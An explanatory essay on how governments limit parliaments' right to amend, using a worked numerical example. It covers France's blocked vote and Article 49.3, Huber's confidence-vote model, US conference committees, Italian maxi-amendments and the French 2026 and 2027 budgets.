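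The debate had lasted 74 hours when Dussopt requested the blocked vote and passed 100 before it ended, so about a quarter of it took place under the procedure. This supports a complaint by Ravier, Anthoine and colleagues (2021) in *Amendement n° 380*, another attempt to abolish the blocked vote, which the Assembly rejected. They argued that the procedure saves no time, because members still discuss every amendment, and that it makes those discussions pointless. The claim that it saves no time may go too far. Patrick Kanner, the Socialist leader in the Senate, thought more than 30 hours of debate remained when Dussopt made his request, which suggests only a small saving, but further sub-amendments and points of order could have taken much longer.

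The vote came late on 11 March, with 195 in favour, 112 against and 37 abstentions, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi de financement rectificative de la sécurité sociale pour 2023* (2023) for that day.

Most of the left's amendments would have lost anyway, so the government did not override a majority some 900 times. Many differed only in the profession named or the date of a report, and Dussopt said their purpose was to prevent a vote before the deadline. But amendment 2138 shows that this Senate was willing to defy the government on particular points. After the break, it could do so only by rejecting the whole package.

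Bundling mattered less here than it might have, because the Sénat had already held a separate recorded vote on Article 7, which raised the retirement age and was the least popular part of the reform. But bundling did affect opponents who liked some of the later articles. Article 11 gave pension credit for publicly funded work placements that young people had done in the 1980s. Marie-Noëlle Lienemann, who sat with the Communist group, said her side would probably have voted for it if it could. With one vote on everything, they had to either support the whole reform or vote against a measure they favoured.

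### What the Constitutional Council requires

Deputies and senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews legislation before it takes effect. They objected to the government using several procedures, one after another, to speed the bill through. In *Décision n° 2023-849 DC du 14 avril 2023* (2023), the Council assessed whether parliamentary debate had been clear and sincere.

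The Council examined each procedure and found that none, applied according to the chambers' own rules, had substantially harmed the debate. It called the combination unusual but accepted it as a response to how the debate had gone. Using several procedures together to save time does not in itself make a law unconstitutional. The Council also rejected complaints based on the right of amendment, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2023-849 DC du 14 avril 2023* (2023).

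This test gives approvers little protection against the failure in the worked example, because it concerns the quality of debate, and members can still debate under a blocked vote. A government could let them argue for 50 clearly and sincerely for days and then put only 80 to the vote.

### How often governments have used it

The best official figures cover five separate years. Zimmermann (2009), in *Question écrite n° 67418*, a deputy from the governing party, told the minister for relations with parliament that she was worried by the growing use of the procedure and asked how many texts it had affected. He replied in March 2010:

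| Year | National Assembly | Senate | Both chambers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| 1995 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1999 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2004 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2009 | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The figures support her concern about 2009 but don't show a steady rise, since 1991 was higher still. They also cover only five years, chosen by the person asking, so they are weak evidence about the years in between.

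Ravier and colleagues put the total since 1958 at more than 250. That looks low, or else use was very uneven, because the five years in the table already account for 81. They also wrote, wrongly, that governments had not used the procedure since 2010. In the 2023 debate, Dussopt reminded the Sénat that a Socialist minister had used it there in April 2013, after 18 hours of debate on an employment bill. Claude Malhuret, a senator who supported the pension reform, counted nine uses under François Hollande, who was president from 2012 to 2017. Both men were defending their own side's use of the procedure, so their figures show that its use continued but are a poor basis for a trend.

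### How it differs from filling the tree

A US majority leader has to act before other senators get the floor, but a French government can let members submit hundreds of amendments, listen to the arguments and lose a vote or two before choosing which amendments to put to the vote.

A determined majority of US senators could reopen a full amendment tree, but a majority in a French chamber cannot refuse a blocked vote or add an amendment to the list. It can only vote the text down, or threaten to do so in the hope that the government will accept more amendments.

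The French blocked vote is easier to see, because the minister has to ask for it openly. It can still look generous to someone who counts only successful amendments. That count would include dozens on the pension bill, but none from other senators on a bill where the leader had filled the tree.

### How an outsider can detect it

A reader can detect this failure by comparing the amendments that members debated with those in the text they voted on, and then finding out who removed the others. French records make this fairly easy. The contents pages of the Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral, Séance du samedi 11 mars 2023* (2023) list the amendments and what happened to each. If an amendment has an author, a speech and an official opinion but was neither voted on nor withdrawn, someone other than the chamber disposed of it.

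The share of amendments that disappears is a weak guide by itself. On the pension bill, the minister kept about 6 per cent of the pending amendments, but a chamber voting freely might have kept no more, because so many were meant to slow the bill down. Some amendments also disappear because they are redundant. On 11 March, several senators withdrew amendments extending a pension bonus for parents of three or more children to the liberal professions, because the committee's version, which the minister had accepted, did the same thing.

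Adopted amendments that the proposer opposed are better evidence of a real right to amend. An approver with a working right will sometimes pass them, as the Senate did with amendment 2138. Under a blocked vote there can be none, however many amendments the final text contains. If the proposer supported every amendment on a long list of those adopted, the next step is to find out whether the others were voted down or never put to a vote.

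## Check what refusal costs: Article 49.3 and confidence votes

A chamber can reject the text in a blocked vote, and the only consequence is that existing law stays in force. Under Article 49.3, by contrast, the prime minister stakes the government's survival on a bill, and the National Assembly can stop the bill only by bringing the government down. Deputies who want 50 and face a text at 90 must weigh the text together with everything else a change of government would bring.

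### How the procedure works

The Council of Ministers, the cabinet meeting chaired by the president, must discuss using Article 49.3 before the prime minister can do so. Carpentier explains in *Le recours à l’article 49, alinéa 3 de la Constitution en matière* that this discussion allows the prime minister to use the procedure but doesn't require it, and that one discussion covers every later use on the same bill.

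The prime minister then declares in the Assembly that the government stakes its responsibility on the text. This can happen at every reading, at almost any moment between the opening of the debate and the vote on the last article. Debate stops at once, and deputies can no longer vote on the remaining amendments.

The government decides what the text contains. It can keep amendments the Assembly adopted, drop them, or add others that deputies never reached. The Assembly prints the result as an annex to the record of the sitting.

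Deputies then have 24 hours to file a motion of censure. According to the Assemblée nationale's *La mise en cause de la responsabilité du Gouvernement*, the motion needs the signatures of a tenth of the members, or 58 when no seat is vacant. If nobody files one, the bill passes when the 24 hours are up. If somebody does, the vote must wait at least 48 hours, a delay meant to let tempers cool.

Only deputies who support the censure motion vote on it. It needs an absolute majority of all members, which is 289 when no seat is vacant, so deputies who are undecided or absent help the government as much as those who back it.

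If the motion fails, the bill counts as adopted by the Assembly. If it passes, the government must resign and the bill is rejected too. Carpentier notes that the constitution is explicit about the bill's fate only when the motion fails, so a minority reading would let the Assembly resume the debate where it had stopped if the motion passes. Most lawyers think the bill is rejected, and the 1958 drafting papers support that reading.

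A bill that passes the Assembly this way still goes to the Senate, but it can become law even if the Senate rejects it. In 1967 Georges Pompidou's government used Article 49.3 every time the Assembly considered a bill allowing the government to legislate by decree. The Senate rejected the bill each time, and it became law without either chamber voting for it.

### Where it came from and how often governments use it

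Prime ministers of the Fourth Republic could already make a bill a question of confidence, but a government could lose the vote and formally remain in office. Huber (1996) points out in *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies* that more votes against than for were enough to defeat the bill, while removing the government took an absolute majority of members.

In January 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard proposed requiring deputies who wanted to censure a government over a bill to name the next prime minister and supply an alternative text (La Grande Conversation, *Vie et mort du 49.3*, 2023). The Assembly adopted his reform in March, but the Fourth Republic collapsed soon afterwards. The new constitution still tied a bill's fate to the government's but dropped both conditions.

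Michel Debré defended Article 49.3 in August 1958 as a somewhat exceptional way to pass an indispensable text. Paul Reynaud, who chaired the committee that reviewed the draft, complained that the article reduced parliament's lawmaking power to a mere veto.

More than half of all uses of Article 49.3 up to January 2024 came in two Assemblies where the government lacked an absolute majority. Governments had used the procedure 89 times by October 2022, 28 of them under Michel Rocard, according to the Revue Politique et Parlementaire (2022). The Assemblée nationale's guide lists another 23 uses between the elections of June 2022 and January 2024, which makes 112. It also lists 39 in the Assembly of 1988 to 1993, which are already included in the 89.

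Deputies have often let the deadline pass without filing a censure motion. De Saint Sernin counts 67 motions in response to the first 100 uses of Article 49.3. Since one use can prompt several motions, at least 33 of those uses met with none.

According to the guide, governments have also used Article 49.3 to end debates that opponents were prolonging with amendments, which was not its original purpose. A high number of uses therefore does not prove that governments repeatedly overrode hostile majorities.

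### Why a budget takes several uses

The first part of a French budget bill covers revenue and the overall balance, and the second covers spending. A chamber must adopt the first part before it can debate the second. In October 1979 the Assembly rejected the article that set the balance for 1980. Raymond Barre's government went on to the second part anyway and later used Article 49.3 on the whole bill. The Constitutional Council struck down the entire budget that December because the Assembly had never adopted the first part.

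Carpentier (2024) explains in *La jurisprudence sur l'ordre d'examen des parties et le recours partiel au* that the decision left governments a way round the problem. They could use Article 49.3 on the first part, and then again on the second part together with the whole bill. Barre did this in January 1980. Rocard went further in November 1990 and used it on just five budget articles, which created a new social security tax.

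Left-wing deputies argued in 2022 that a 2008 change in the article's wording, from "text" to "bill", had ended this partial use. The Council disagreed. Carpentier observes that in the next two years the Assembly no longer debated the balance of the budget in open session, although the Council had treated that debate in 1979 as the purpose of the first part.

Each use gives deputies a new chance to censure the government, and each further reading of the budget may require more uses.

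### Two separate effects

Article 49.3 reverses the default, so a bill passes unless enough deputies act against it. It also discourages refusal, because rejecting the bill brings down the government. Either effect could exist without the other, and they hurt approvers in different ways.

The 100 members are the same as before, and the fallback is 20. Of these members, 45 want 80 or more, the six moderates want 50, and 49 want less. The government proposes its ideal, 90. We assume for now that nobody cares whether the government survives. The 55 members who want 50 or less all prefer 20 to 90. If they all turn up, the text fails under either rule, since a censure motion needs only 51 votes.

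Now suppose that five of the 55 opponents stay away. In an ordinary vote the text still loses, by 50 to 45. Under the reversed default it passes, because censure needs 51 votes and gets only 50. The reversal matters when some opponents are absent, undecided or unwilling to commit themselves in public, though it doesn't change what anyone thinks of the text.

Members will accept a worse text when refusing it would also bring down a government they want to keep. Suppose all 55 are present, but for each of the six moderates the fall of the government would be as bad as moving policy 10 points further from what they want. Refusing now leaves a moderate with the fallback, which is 30 points away, plus a loss of 10. A moderate therefore accepts any text up to 40 points from their preferred policy of 50, including one at 90. The other 49 members vote for censure but the six do not, so the proposer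 gets the policy it wanted, 90.

With the devices described so far, the deciding approver could always insist on the fallback. Here it ends up 40 points from its ideal when the fallback was only 30 away, so it would be better off if the government had never brought the bill.

The price also gives the proposer power where it had none:

| Fallback | Result if refusal costs nothing | Result if refusal costs 10 |
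|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 90 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 |

In the third row, existing law already matches what the approver wants, so a proposer who can only make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can't change it. If the proposer can also threaten a loss of 10, policy moves 10 points away from the approver's ideal.

A government can make the same threat on one bill after another. Suppose two bills would each leave the approver eight points worse off than existing law, while refusing either would leave it 10 points worse off. The approver accepts both and loses 16 points. If it expected the next government to leave both laws alone, it would have done better to refuse the first bill and lose only 10. A government could make the threat twice in the same autumn, because the state budget and the social security budget reach the Assembly as separate bills. Splitting a single budget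 into parts does not work in quite the same way, because the last use of Article 49.3 covers the whole bill and deputies can still reject everything at that point.

A British case shows that the consequences of refusal can matter even when votes are counted in the ordinary way. In July 1993 John Major's government lost a Commons vote on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, because about 20 Conservative rebels sided with the opposition. Major then made his policy a question of confidence and announced that he would call an election if he lost. Polls suggested the Conservatives would lose that election. The rebels returned to the party line, and he won by 339 to 299, although the treaty policy had not changed. By Huber's account, the rebels gave way once a second refusal meant an election.

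### Huber's model

Huber compared 18 democracies and found that all except Iceland had a rule or convention that let the prime minister tie a policy to the government's survival. In most of them, the confidence motion needs a simple majority of those voting. France, Belgium and Germany count abstentions for the government, while Spain counts them against it.

He then built a model with three kinds of player: a cabinet minister, the prime minister, and the parties or factions that make up the government's majority. They move in this order:

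1. The minister proposes a bill.
2. Each member of the majority proposes a policy. If all of them propose the same one, it becomes parliament's bill. If they differ, the status quo stands.
3. The prime minister either accepts that result, which ends the game, or calls a confidence vote on any policy at all.
4. Each member of the majority accepts the prime minister's policy or votes to bring the government down. One refusal is enough, and policy then stays at the status quo.

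Members care about policy, and they also bear a "censure cost" if the government falls. They might lose their seats in an election, lose access to patronage, or get a new government whose policies they like less. A member with censure cost *c* accepts a policy *x* over the status quo *x*₀ if

*u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*x*₀) − *c*

where *u* measures how much the member likes each policy. For the moderates of the example, who lose a point for each point of distance from 50, the right-hand side is −30 − 10. They accept everything from 10 to 90.

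The prime minister picks their favorite of the policies that every member of the majority would accept, so the party with the least to lose from the government's fall sets the limit. If the majority also includes a party that wants 40 and would lose nothing if the government fell, that party accepts only policies from 20 to 60, and the prime minister has to settle for 60.

Huber's main result is that this power shapes policy even when the prime minister never uses it. Members know what would happen in a confidence vote, so they have no reason to pass anything the prime minister would overturn. Suppose the bad publicity from calling the vote would set the prime minister back five points. If the majority passes 85 in an ordinary debate, the prime minister lets it stand, because the bad publicity would cancel the five points gained by moving to 90. The record would show an open debate and an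 ordinary vote, and parliament would appear to have chosen the text.

In the model, confidence votes happen because parties want voters to see where they stand. A party can publicly demand 50, knowing that the prime minister will impose 90 and that it will not have to vote for 90 itself. If that display is worth more to the party than the few points it could gain by agreeing to 85, it prefers to provoke the confidence vote. Frequent confidence votes are therefore a sign that the government's supporters need to look different from one another, but a poor measure of how far the government and parliament disagree.

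Huber argues that deputies cannot credibly answer with a threat of their own, telling the prime minister to move to 50 or face censure. A censure motion removes a government but enacts no policy. As long as the majority would rather have the prime minister's text than keep the status quo and go through a crisis, carrying out the threat would hurt the deputies who made it.

The model assumes that the prime minister knows exactly how much each party would accept, so the government never asks for too much and almost never falls. It also assumes that members of the majority never gain from the government's fall, because if they did, they could already have removed it. Neither assumption held in France in December 2024.

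### The pension reform in 2023

After the Senate passed the pension bill under the blocked vote described in the previous check, a joint committee of both chambers agreed on a common text. On 16 March 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne used Article 49.3 on that text in the Assembly, where the president's supporters lacked a majority and depended on the conservative Republicans.

The Assembly had not reached the article on the retirement age at first reading, so it never voted on raising the age. The only way left to oppose the change was to censure the government.

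On 20 March a motion from a small centrist group won 278 votes, nine short of the 287 it needed. Nineteen Republicans voted for it against their leaders' advice. A separate motion from the National Rally, the far-right party led in the Assembly by Marine Le Pen, won 94 votes.

Borne presumably expected to lose an ordinary vote, or at least thought the risk of losing was too high. If so, some deputies who would have voted against the reform were not willing to bring down the government over it. Carpentier, who finished his study of Article 49.3 three days before Borne used it, thought it almost certain that the president would respond to a successful censure by dissolving the Assembly. Republicans who disliked the reform therefore had reason to hesitate, because a dissolution would have forced them to defend their seats.

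The result does not show how much of this came from the consequences of refusal and how much from the reversed default. Some Republicans may have wanted the reform and been glad to avoid voting for it. Others may have opposed it but feared an election. Both groups stayed out of the vote on 20 March.

### The fall of the Barnier government

Until December 2024, no government had fallen over a text on which it had used Article 49.3. Michel Barnier became prime minister that September, after early elections had left the Assembly split into three blocs. His government depended on the National Rally's tolerance. The left filed a censure motion in October, but without the National Rally's support it got only 197 votes.

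On 2 December Barnier used Article 49.3 on the social security budget for 2025. He had made concessions to the National Rally in the days before, including dropping a planned rise in the electricity tax, but he refused its demand on pension increases. Two days later the left and the National Rally voted together for censure. The motion needed 288 votes and won 331. The government resigned and the bill failed.

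Deputies risked less by refusing than they had in 2023. The constitution forbids a second dissolution within a year of early elections, and the last ones had ended in July 2024. The threat of dissolution that Carpentier had taken for granted was therefore unavailable, and deputies who voted for censure in December knew they could not lose their seats before the following summer.

Some of them may even have wanted the government to fall. A proposer gains from linking a text to its own survival only if the approvers want the proposer to survive. Suppose the deciding approver would now welcome the government's fall as much as a gain of 10 points. If it refuses, it gets a fallback 30 points from its ideal and a benefit of 10, so it accepts only texts within 20 points of its ideal, and none above 70. A text at 80 would have passed on its own but fails when it is tied to the government's survival.

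Deputies gained less from the refusal than this may suggest. The vote rejected one version of the text, but the bill remained before parliament. The next prime minister, François Bayrou, took it up again with further concessions and used Article 49.3 himself, and it was in force by the end of February 2025.

### The 2026 budget

Bayrou fell in September 2025, after losing a general vote of confidence he had asked for. His successor, Sébastien Lecornu, tried giving up Article 49.3. In his policy speech that October, Lecornu (2025) told deputies that "without 49.3" and without an absolute majority, parliament would have the last word on the budget.

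Lecornu kept his promise for the social security budget, and the Assembly passed it in December by an ordinary vote. For the state budget, deputies could find majorities for individual amendments but not for the bill as a whole. On 20 January 2026 Lecornu told them that the bill could no longer pass in any form, and used Article 49.3 on the revenue part. The official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du mardi 20 janvier 2026* (2026), shows that he spoke after more than 350 hours of debate on the two budgets. The president of the Assembly suspended the discussion and gave deputies until 5.05 p.m. the next day to file a motion.

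On 23 January, a motion from the left won 269 votes and one from the National Rally and its allies won 142, with 288 needed. About half an hour after the second result, in what he called a particularly empty chamber, Lecornu used the procedure again on the spending part and the whole bill.

| Date of vote | Text | Votes for the leading motion | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | Pension reform | 278 | 287 |
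| 4 December 2024 | Social security budget for 2025 | 331 | 288 |
| 23 January 2026 | 2026 budget, revenue | 269 | 288 |
| 27 January 2026 | 2026 budget, spending and whole bill | 267 | 289 |

The number of votes needed varies slightly with the number of occupied seats. The figures for the last row come from Bloomberg's *France Closes In on Budget as Premier Survives Censure Votes* (2026). Lecornu used the procedure a third time on 30 January and survived two more motions on 2 February.

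The government survived because the Socialists did not join the rest of the left in voting against it. Ara's *Lecornu survives the votes of no confidence and France emerges from political* (2026) describes the government's concessions to them as the key to its survival. During the debate on 23 January, Éric Coquerel, a deputy of the radical left, listed some of these concessions to belittle them: one-euro meals for all students, an extra 50 euros on a benefit for low-paid workers, and 800 more assistants for pupils with disabilities. Lecornu said the text was no longer the government's original one and contained something from almost everybody.

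In the terms of the example, the government did not get its 90. It had to find out how much the Socialists would accept and write that into the text. But the government chose what to concede, and no deputy could put a different version to the vote.

Le Pen had another explanation, telling the chamber that the only majority Lecornu had found consisted of deputies who trembled at the thought of new elections. By then the president could dissolve the Assembly again, so refusal carried roughly the same risk as in 2023. She had an interest in saying so, and we can't tell from the votes whether the Socialists held back because of the concessions or because they feared losing their seats. The two motives are also connected, since a party that fears an election will settle for smaller concessions.

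Lecornu's account, in the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du vendredi 23 janvier 2026* (2026), fits Huber's explanation of why confidence votes happen. He complained that once the press began to speculate about Article 49.3, some deputies stopped working on a compromise because they assumed the government would take over. Every party then criticized the budget without having to vote for it.

His promise had protected the deputies' amendments for about three months, but it was only a political commitment, and he could withdraw it when it became inconvenient. Le Pen quoted his earlier words to him, but he stayed in office.

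### Italy's replacement amendments

Italian governments reach a similar result with an amendment of their own. The constitution requires each chamber to approve a bill article by article and then as a whole. Near the end of a debate, the government files a single amendment, called a *maxi-emendamento*, that replaces the bill with one very long article, and makes the vote on it a question of confidence. Members can then vote only on that amendment, and if it passes, all the others lapse.

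Huber describes a similar early case. In March 1995 Prime Minister Lamberto Dini brought a package of tax rises and savings to the lower house, where members proposed more than 150 amendments and adopted several expensive ones. Dini called a confidence vote on a version that left out the adopted amendments and many not yet voted on. He won the vote and got the savings he wanted.

When an Italian government makes a text a matter of confidence, the text still fails unless more members vote for it than against it. Members vote by name, so the government's supporters have to approve the text openly. A member who objects to one paragraph has to vote against all of them, as under the French blocked vote, and also against the government.

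Italy's 2019 budget was an extreme case of combining a replacement amendment with a confidence vote. Just before Christmas 2018, after renegotiating its plans with the European Commission, the government submitted a new version of the budget to the Senate as a replacement amendment. Senators had only hours to examine it before the confidence vote. The first article of the resulting law has 1,143 paragraphs.

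Thirty-seven senators of the opposition Democratic Party complained to the Constitutional Court that this had left their role without substance. In Order 17 of 2019 the Court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible. It cited the long-established practice, the talks with the Commission and the deadline for the budget, and concluded that the breach was not plain enough for it to intervene. But it accepted for the first time that individual members of parliament may bring such a case, criticized the practice, and warned that similar conduct might fail its review in future. In 2020 it dismissed another complaint, about the following year's budget.

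The warning gives Italian members of parliament slightly more to rely on than the French Constitutional Council's test of clear and sincere debate, because it concerns their right to examine and amend the text. So far it has not led to any amendment being restored.

### How to apply the test

A reader can test any procedure by listing what would happen if the approver refused the text, then setting aside whatever follows from not having the text. Any harm to the approver that remains is a penalty for refusing. If parliament rejects a budget, for example, the state may have to run on last year's figures. That can be very unpleasant, but it is the fallback and belongs in the first column of the table above. An early election triggered by the refusal is part of the penalty, because it does not follow from the content of the budget.

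Speeches against censure often show the difference between supporting a text and wanting the government to stay in office. On 23 January 2026, Nicolas Metzdorf, a deputy from New Caledonia, urged colleagues to keep the government in office partly because the territory needed the budget and partly because agreements on its political future needed stability. The first reason concerned the text, but the second would have applied equally if he had detested the budget.

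What refusal would cost can vary between approvers and over time, as the contrast between 2023 and 2024 shows. The consequences that matter are those for the members whose votes decide the result. A party that already wants the government gone loses nothing by refusing, so its loud opposition doesn't show that the other members can refuse without losing anything.

The default needs its own check, since it can defeat approvers even when they would face no penalty for refusing. If a member's doing nothing helps the text pass, the number of opponents is a poor guide to whether they can stop it.

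Finally, the test applies to powers the proposer holds in reserve. If a prime minister could attach a confidence vote to any bill, members may already have trimmed their amendments to avoid one. The text could therefore be at 85 even if the prime minister has not used the procedure in a long run of ordinary votes.

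## Check whether adopted amendments survive to the final text

An amendment that wins a vote can still be removed before the bill becomes law. Many bills go to another chamber, or to a committee that reconciles two versions, and end with a vote on a text that nobody can amend. A proposer who controls that text can drop what the approvers added and ask them to accept or reject the result. In the US Senate, a substitute can remove adopted amendments within a single chamber. The cases below mostly involve two chambers, or a government that acts after parliament has finished.

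### The worked example with a last stage

The 100 members are the same as before, and the fallback is 20. The proposer brings a bill at 90, and the chamber amends it to 50 by 55 votes to 45. Nobody has filled the available places for amendments, picked which ones get a vote or threatened to resign, so the right to amend passes the first three checks.

The proposer then returns with a text at 80, at a stage where the rules forbid amendments. The members can no longer choose 50, so they compare 80 with 20. The 45 who want 80 or more vote yes. The six moderates voted for 50 earlier and their preferences have not changed, but they are indifferent between 80 and 20 and also vote yes. The text passes by 51 to 49.

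With one rule changed, the version the chamber amended becomes law if the chamber refuses the last text. Refusal then leads to 50, and only an offer of 50 can pass. An offer of 60 loses by 55 to 45, and an offer of 40 loses because the moderates and the 45 members who want more vote against it.

Both versions have the same members, first vote and proposer's aims. The right to amend was worth nothing in the first version and 30 points in the second only because the consequences of a failed last vote were different.

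In practice a refusal may lead to more bargaining, and members may not know how it would end. Suppose the moderates think there is an even chance that the bill dies and an even chance that their 50 survives. Refusing then leaves them 15 points from their ideal on average, so they accept anything up to 65.

| If the chamber refuses the last text | Highest last text the moderates accept | Worth of the earlier right |
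|---|---|---|
| Existing law stays at 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Even odds of 20 or 50 | 65 | 15 |
| The amended text at 50 becomes law | 50 | 30 |

### Conference committees in the US Congress

The US House and Senate must pass the same text before a bill can become law. When their versions differ, they can appoint a conference committee, with members (conferees) from both chambers, to write a common version. A majority of each chamber's conferees must sign the report. Each chamber then accepts or rejects the report as a whole.

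In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast used this last stage to explain why Congress's standing committees, which specialize in subjects such as farming or defense, seemed to get much of what they wanted even though the full chamber could amend their bills. A committee can refuse to release a bill, but that does not explain why members hold back from amending one that reaches the floor. Many scholars thought members deferred to one another's committees in return for the same treatment. Shepsle and Weingast asked what stopped a majority from breaking that bargain. They pointed out that conferees came mostly from the committees that had handled the bill, so a committee had another chance to shape the bill after the floor had finished. They called this power an ex post veto, meaning a veto after the fact.

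Changing what the committee wants in the worked example shows how the veto works. Suppose the committee wants 25, the deciding member of the chamber wants 50, and existing law is at 20. If the committee can only withhold the bill, it does so and policy stays at 20, because the chamber would amend the bill to 50, which is much further from 25 than existing law is.

If the committee has a veto at the end and would accept anything from 20 to 30, the chamber stops at 30 because it knows a higher figure would kill the bill. The record shows a successful amendment from 25 to 30, but not that the chamber wanted 50. The chamber still gains from the veto, because without it the committee would not have released the bill.

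If the committee's members can also write the final text, and the other chamber's conferees agree, they can bring back 25. The chamber accepts because 25 is closer to 50 than 20 is. A later veto lets the committee limit what the chamber can ask for, but the power to make the last offer also lets it take back what the chamber won.

Keith Krehbiel objected later in 1987 that a chamber can bypass its conferees. It can avoid a conference by accepting the other chamber's version or exchanging amendments with it. Members can also give their conferees nonbinding instructions. The chamber that votes first on a conference report can send it back for more negotiation. Once that chamber approves the report, the conference dissolves, and the other chamber can only accept or reject it. The order of voting can therefore put the two chambers in different rows of the table above.

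Votes on conference reports are weak evidence of whether members liked the changes. Eckstein (1998) reviewed the research in *Committee Influence on Conference Bills* and found that studies of recorded votes seldom detect a difference between committee members and everyone else on these bills. One reason is that most members vote for the report, since many want some version of the bill to pass and the only alternative is the status quo. In the worked example, the moderates' votes for 80 would likewise look like agreement.

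Eckstein also thought that case studies exaggerated the power of conferees. Scholars tended to pick large, complex bills, where the two versions were far apart and many members would take any version over existing law. Conferees have the most room on those bills because approvers accept more when the fallback is bad, as in Romer and Rosenthal's example of the old bridge. Eckstein added that by the 1990s conference delegations had become larger and more varied, and that party leaders had gained influence over who sat on them at the expense of committee leaders.

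Congress now appoints few conference committees. Leaders more often negotiate a text among themselves and send it between the chambers as an amendment. When such a text reaches the Senate, the majority leader can fill the amendment tree on it, so senators still have to accept or reject the text as a whole.

### Governments that move last

In *Making Policy Stick*, William Heller (2001) asked why governments in multiparty parliaments usually get the policies they want, even where members can amend government bills. He argued that this is largely because governments can make the last offer. A government that can propose a further amendment after everyone else has finished can repair the damage done by hostile amendments without risking its survival.

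How much this helps depends on what the last amendment competes with. If the members choose between the government's final version and the text they have just amended to 50, the government gains nothing on a single line, because no other number can beat 50. It can gain when the bill covers several issues. Suppose a chamber has three blocs, and blocs A and B have amended a government bill together. The scores below compare two versions with the original bill:

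| Bloc | Members | Amended text | Government's last amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | +6 | 0 |
| B | 33 | +2 | +3 |
| C | 33 | −3 | 0 |

The last amendment restores the government's bill but adds a concession to bloc B. It passes 66 to 34 with the votes of B and C. The government succeeds because A has no turn left to reply. If A had one, it would offer B four points and win B back.

Even so, members in this example could have kept their own text by voting down the last amendment. They are worse off when the final vote is between the government's version and existing law, as it was in the worked example.

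In France, when the two chambers disagree on a bill, the government can call a joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators. If the committee agrees on a text, the government decides whether to put it to the chambers, which under Article 45 of the constitution can consider only amendments the government accepts. If the committee fails to agree, each chamber holds another reading, after which the government may ask the National Assembly to decide alone.

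### France's 2027 budget

The 2027 state budget shows how amendments can be lost without any proposer removing them. Deputies spent three weeks on the revenue part and examined 3,392 amendments (Dréant, 2026, *Assemblée nationale : rejet à l'unanimité de la 1re partie du PLF 2027*). They made large changes, deleting a surtax on the profits of large companies and planned savings on a tax allowance for pensioners and on local authorities (Blick, 2026, *Le budget 2027 ne passe pas le cap de l'Assemblée nationale*).

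Just before the final vote on 4 November 2026, the budget minister, David Amiel, told deputies that their version would raise the public deficit from 5 to 5.9 per cent of GDP. Left-wing deputies disputed his figure, but *"Indigeste", "sans cohérence", "contradictoire"* (2026), from the Assembly's television channel LCP, reports that most groups agreed the text was incoherent. The Assembly rejected it by 458 votes to none, with two abstentions.

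The deputies themselves voted down the amended text. Because a chamber must adopt the revenue part before it can debate spending, their vote rejected the whole bill at first reading, and the Senate received the government's original version. Jean-Philippe Tanguy, a National Rally deputy, complained that the government alone controlled the drafting. But the deputies had spent three weeks amending the text before all the groups, including his own, voted to reject it.

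It is not hard to see how a chamber could pass a series of amendments and then reject the result unanimously. Suppose three blocs of equal size vote on three amendments, and score each against what they would get if the bill failed:

| Bloc | Amendment 1 | Amendment 2 | Amendment 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | −5 | −1 |
| B | +2 | −5 | +2 | −1 |
| C | −5 | +2 | +2 | −1 |

Every amendment passes with the votes of two blocs, and every bloc then votes against the package.

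The deputies probably also rejected the budget because a vote for it is commonly taken in France as support for the government, which most groups did not want to give. Rejecting it carried little immediate risk, because the bill would go to the Senate anyway. The prime minister's team called this the "classic scenario" of the last three budgets and compared the first reading to a warm-up in which each party marks its red lines, according to Notimérica's *La Asamblea Nacional francesa rechaza por unanimidad el presupuesto de 2027* (2026). If deputies saw it the same way, they may have passed some amendments only because they did not expect them to become law.

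If deputies had adopted the amended text, it would have gone to the Senate in place of the original. Senators could still have reversed the changes, and the government could later have used Article 49.3 on a version of its own choosing. So by rejecting the text, deputies lost a better starting point but perhaps little else.

The surtax shows how much that starting point mattered. The deputies had deleted it, but it was still in the text that reached the Senate, so senators were choosing how far to reduce a tax that the Assembly had voted to abolish. On 26 November, Vignal (2026) reported in *Budget : le Sénat reconduit la surtaxe sur les grandes entreprises* that senators had renewed the surtax for a third year and cut its yield by 2 billion euros, to 5 billion. The left had tried to increase it.

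Senators adopted the revenue part on 29 November, by 194 votes to 119 according to Montor (2026) in *Budget 2027 : le Sénat sauve les recettes avant une semaine clé*. Clavier (2026) noted in *le Sénat adopte la partie recettes du projet de loi de finances* that senators too had changed it heavily.

Lecornu raised the prospect of using Article 49.3 for both budgets in an interview with *Le Figaro* on 1 December, and put it on the agenda of the next day's cabinet meeting. LCP reported that he was negotiating mainly with the Socialists and the National Rally, either of which could save him from censure. He planned to add new measures to the original text, depending on those talks and on what the Senate did. The previous year he had secured the Socialists' abstention by suspending the pension reform.

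Deputies may recover some of what they voted for in October and November, but only as concessions the government chooses, as with the 2026 budget. On 8 December, RTL's *Le budget de la Sécu revient à l'Assemblée* (2026) reported that the social security budget had returned to the Assembly and that Lecornu might use Article 49.3 on it that afternoon.

### Deadlines and ordinances

French governments have another way to end a budget debate, which no government has yet used. Under the Third and Fourth Republics, parliament often finished the budget late and kept the state running by renewing a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. The 1958 constitution put a stop to this with strict time limits, as the Chaire d'études parlementaires' *Quel budget pour 2027 ?* (2026) recounts. Articles 47 and 47-1 set them as follows:

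| Stage | State budget | Social security budget |
|---|---|---|
| First reading in the Assembly | 40 days | 20 days |
| Senate, if the Assembly runs out of time | 15 days | 15 days |
| Parliament as a whole | 70 days | 50 days |

If the Assembly misses its own deadline on the state budget, the government sends the Senate its original text, along with any adopted amendments it accepts. If the Assembly instead rejects the bill, as it did in November 2026, all the adopted amendments are lost.

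If parliament as a whole has not decided by its deadline, the government may bring the budget into force by ordinance, a decree with the force of law. According to LCP, the ordinance would enact the original text without amendments, and the government can use it only if parliament has not definitively rejected the bill.

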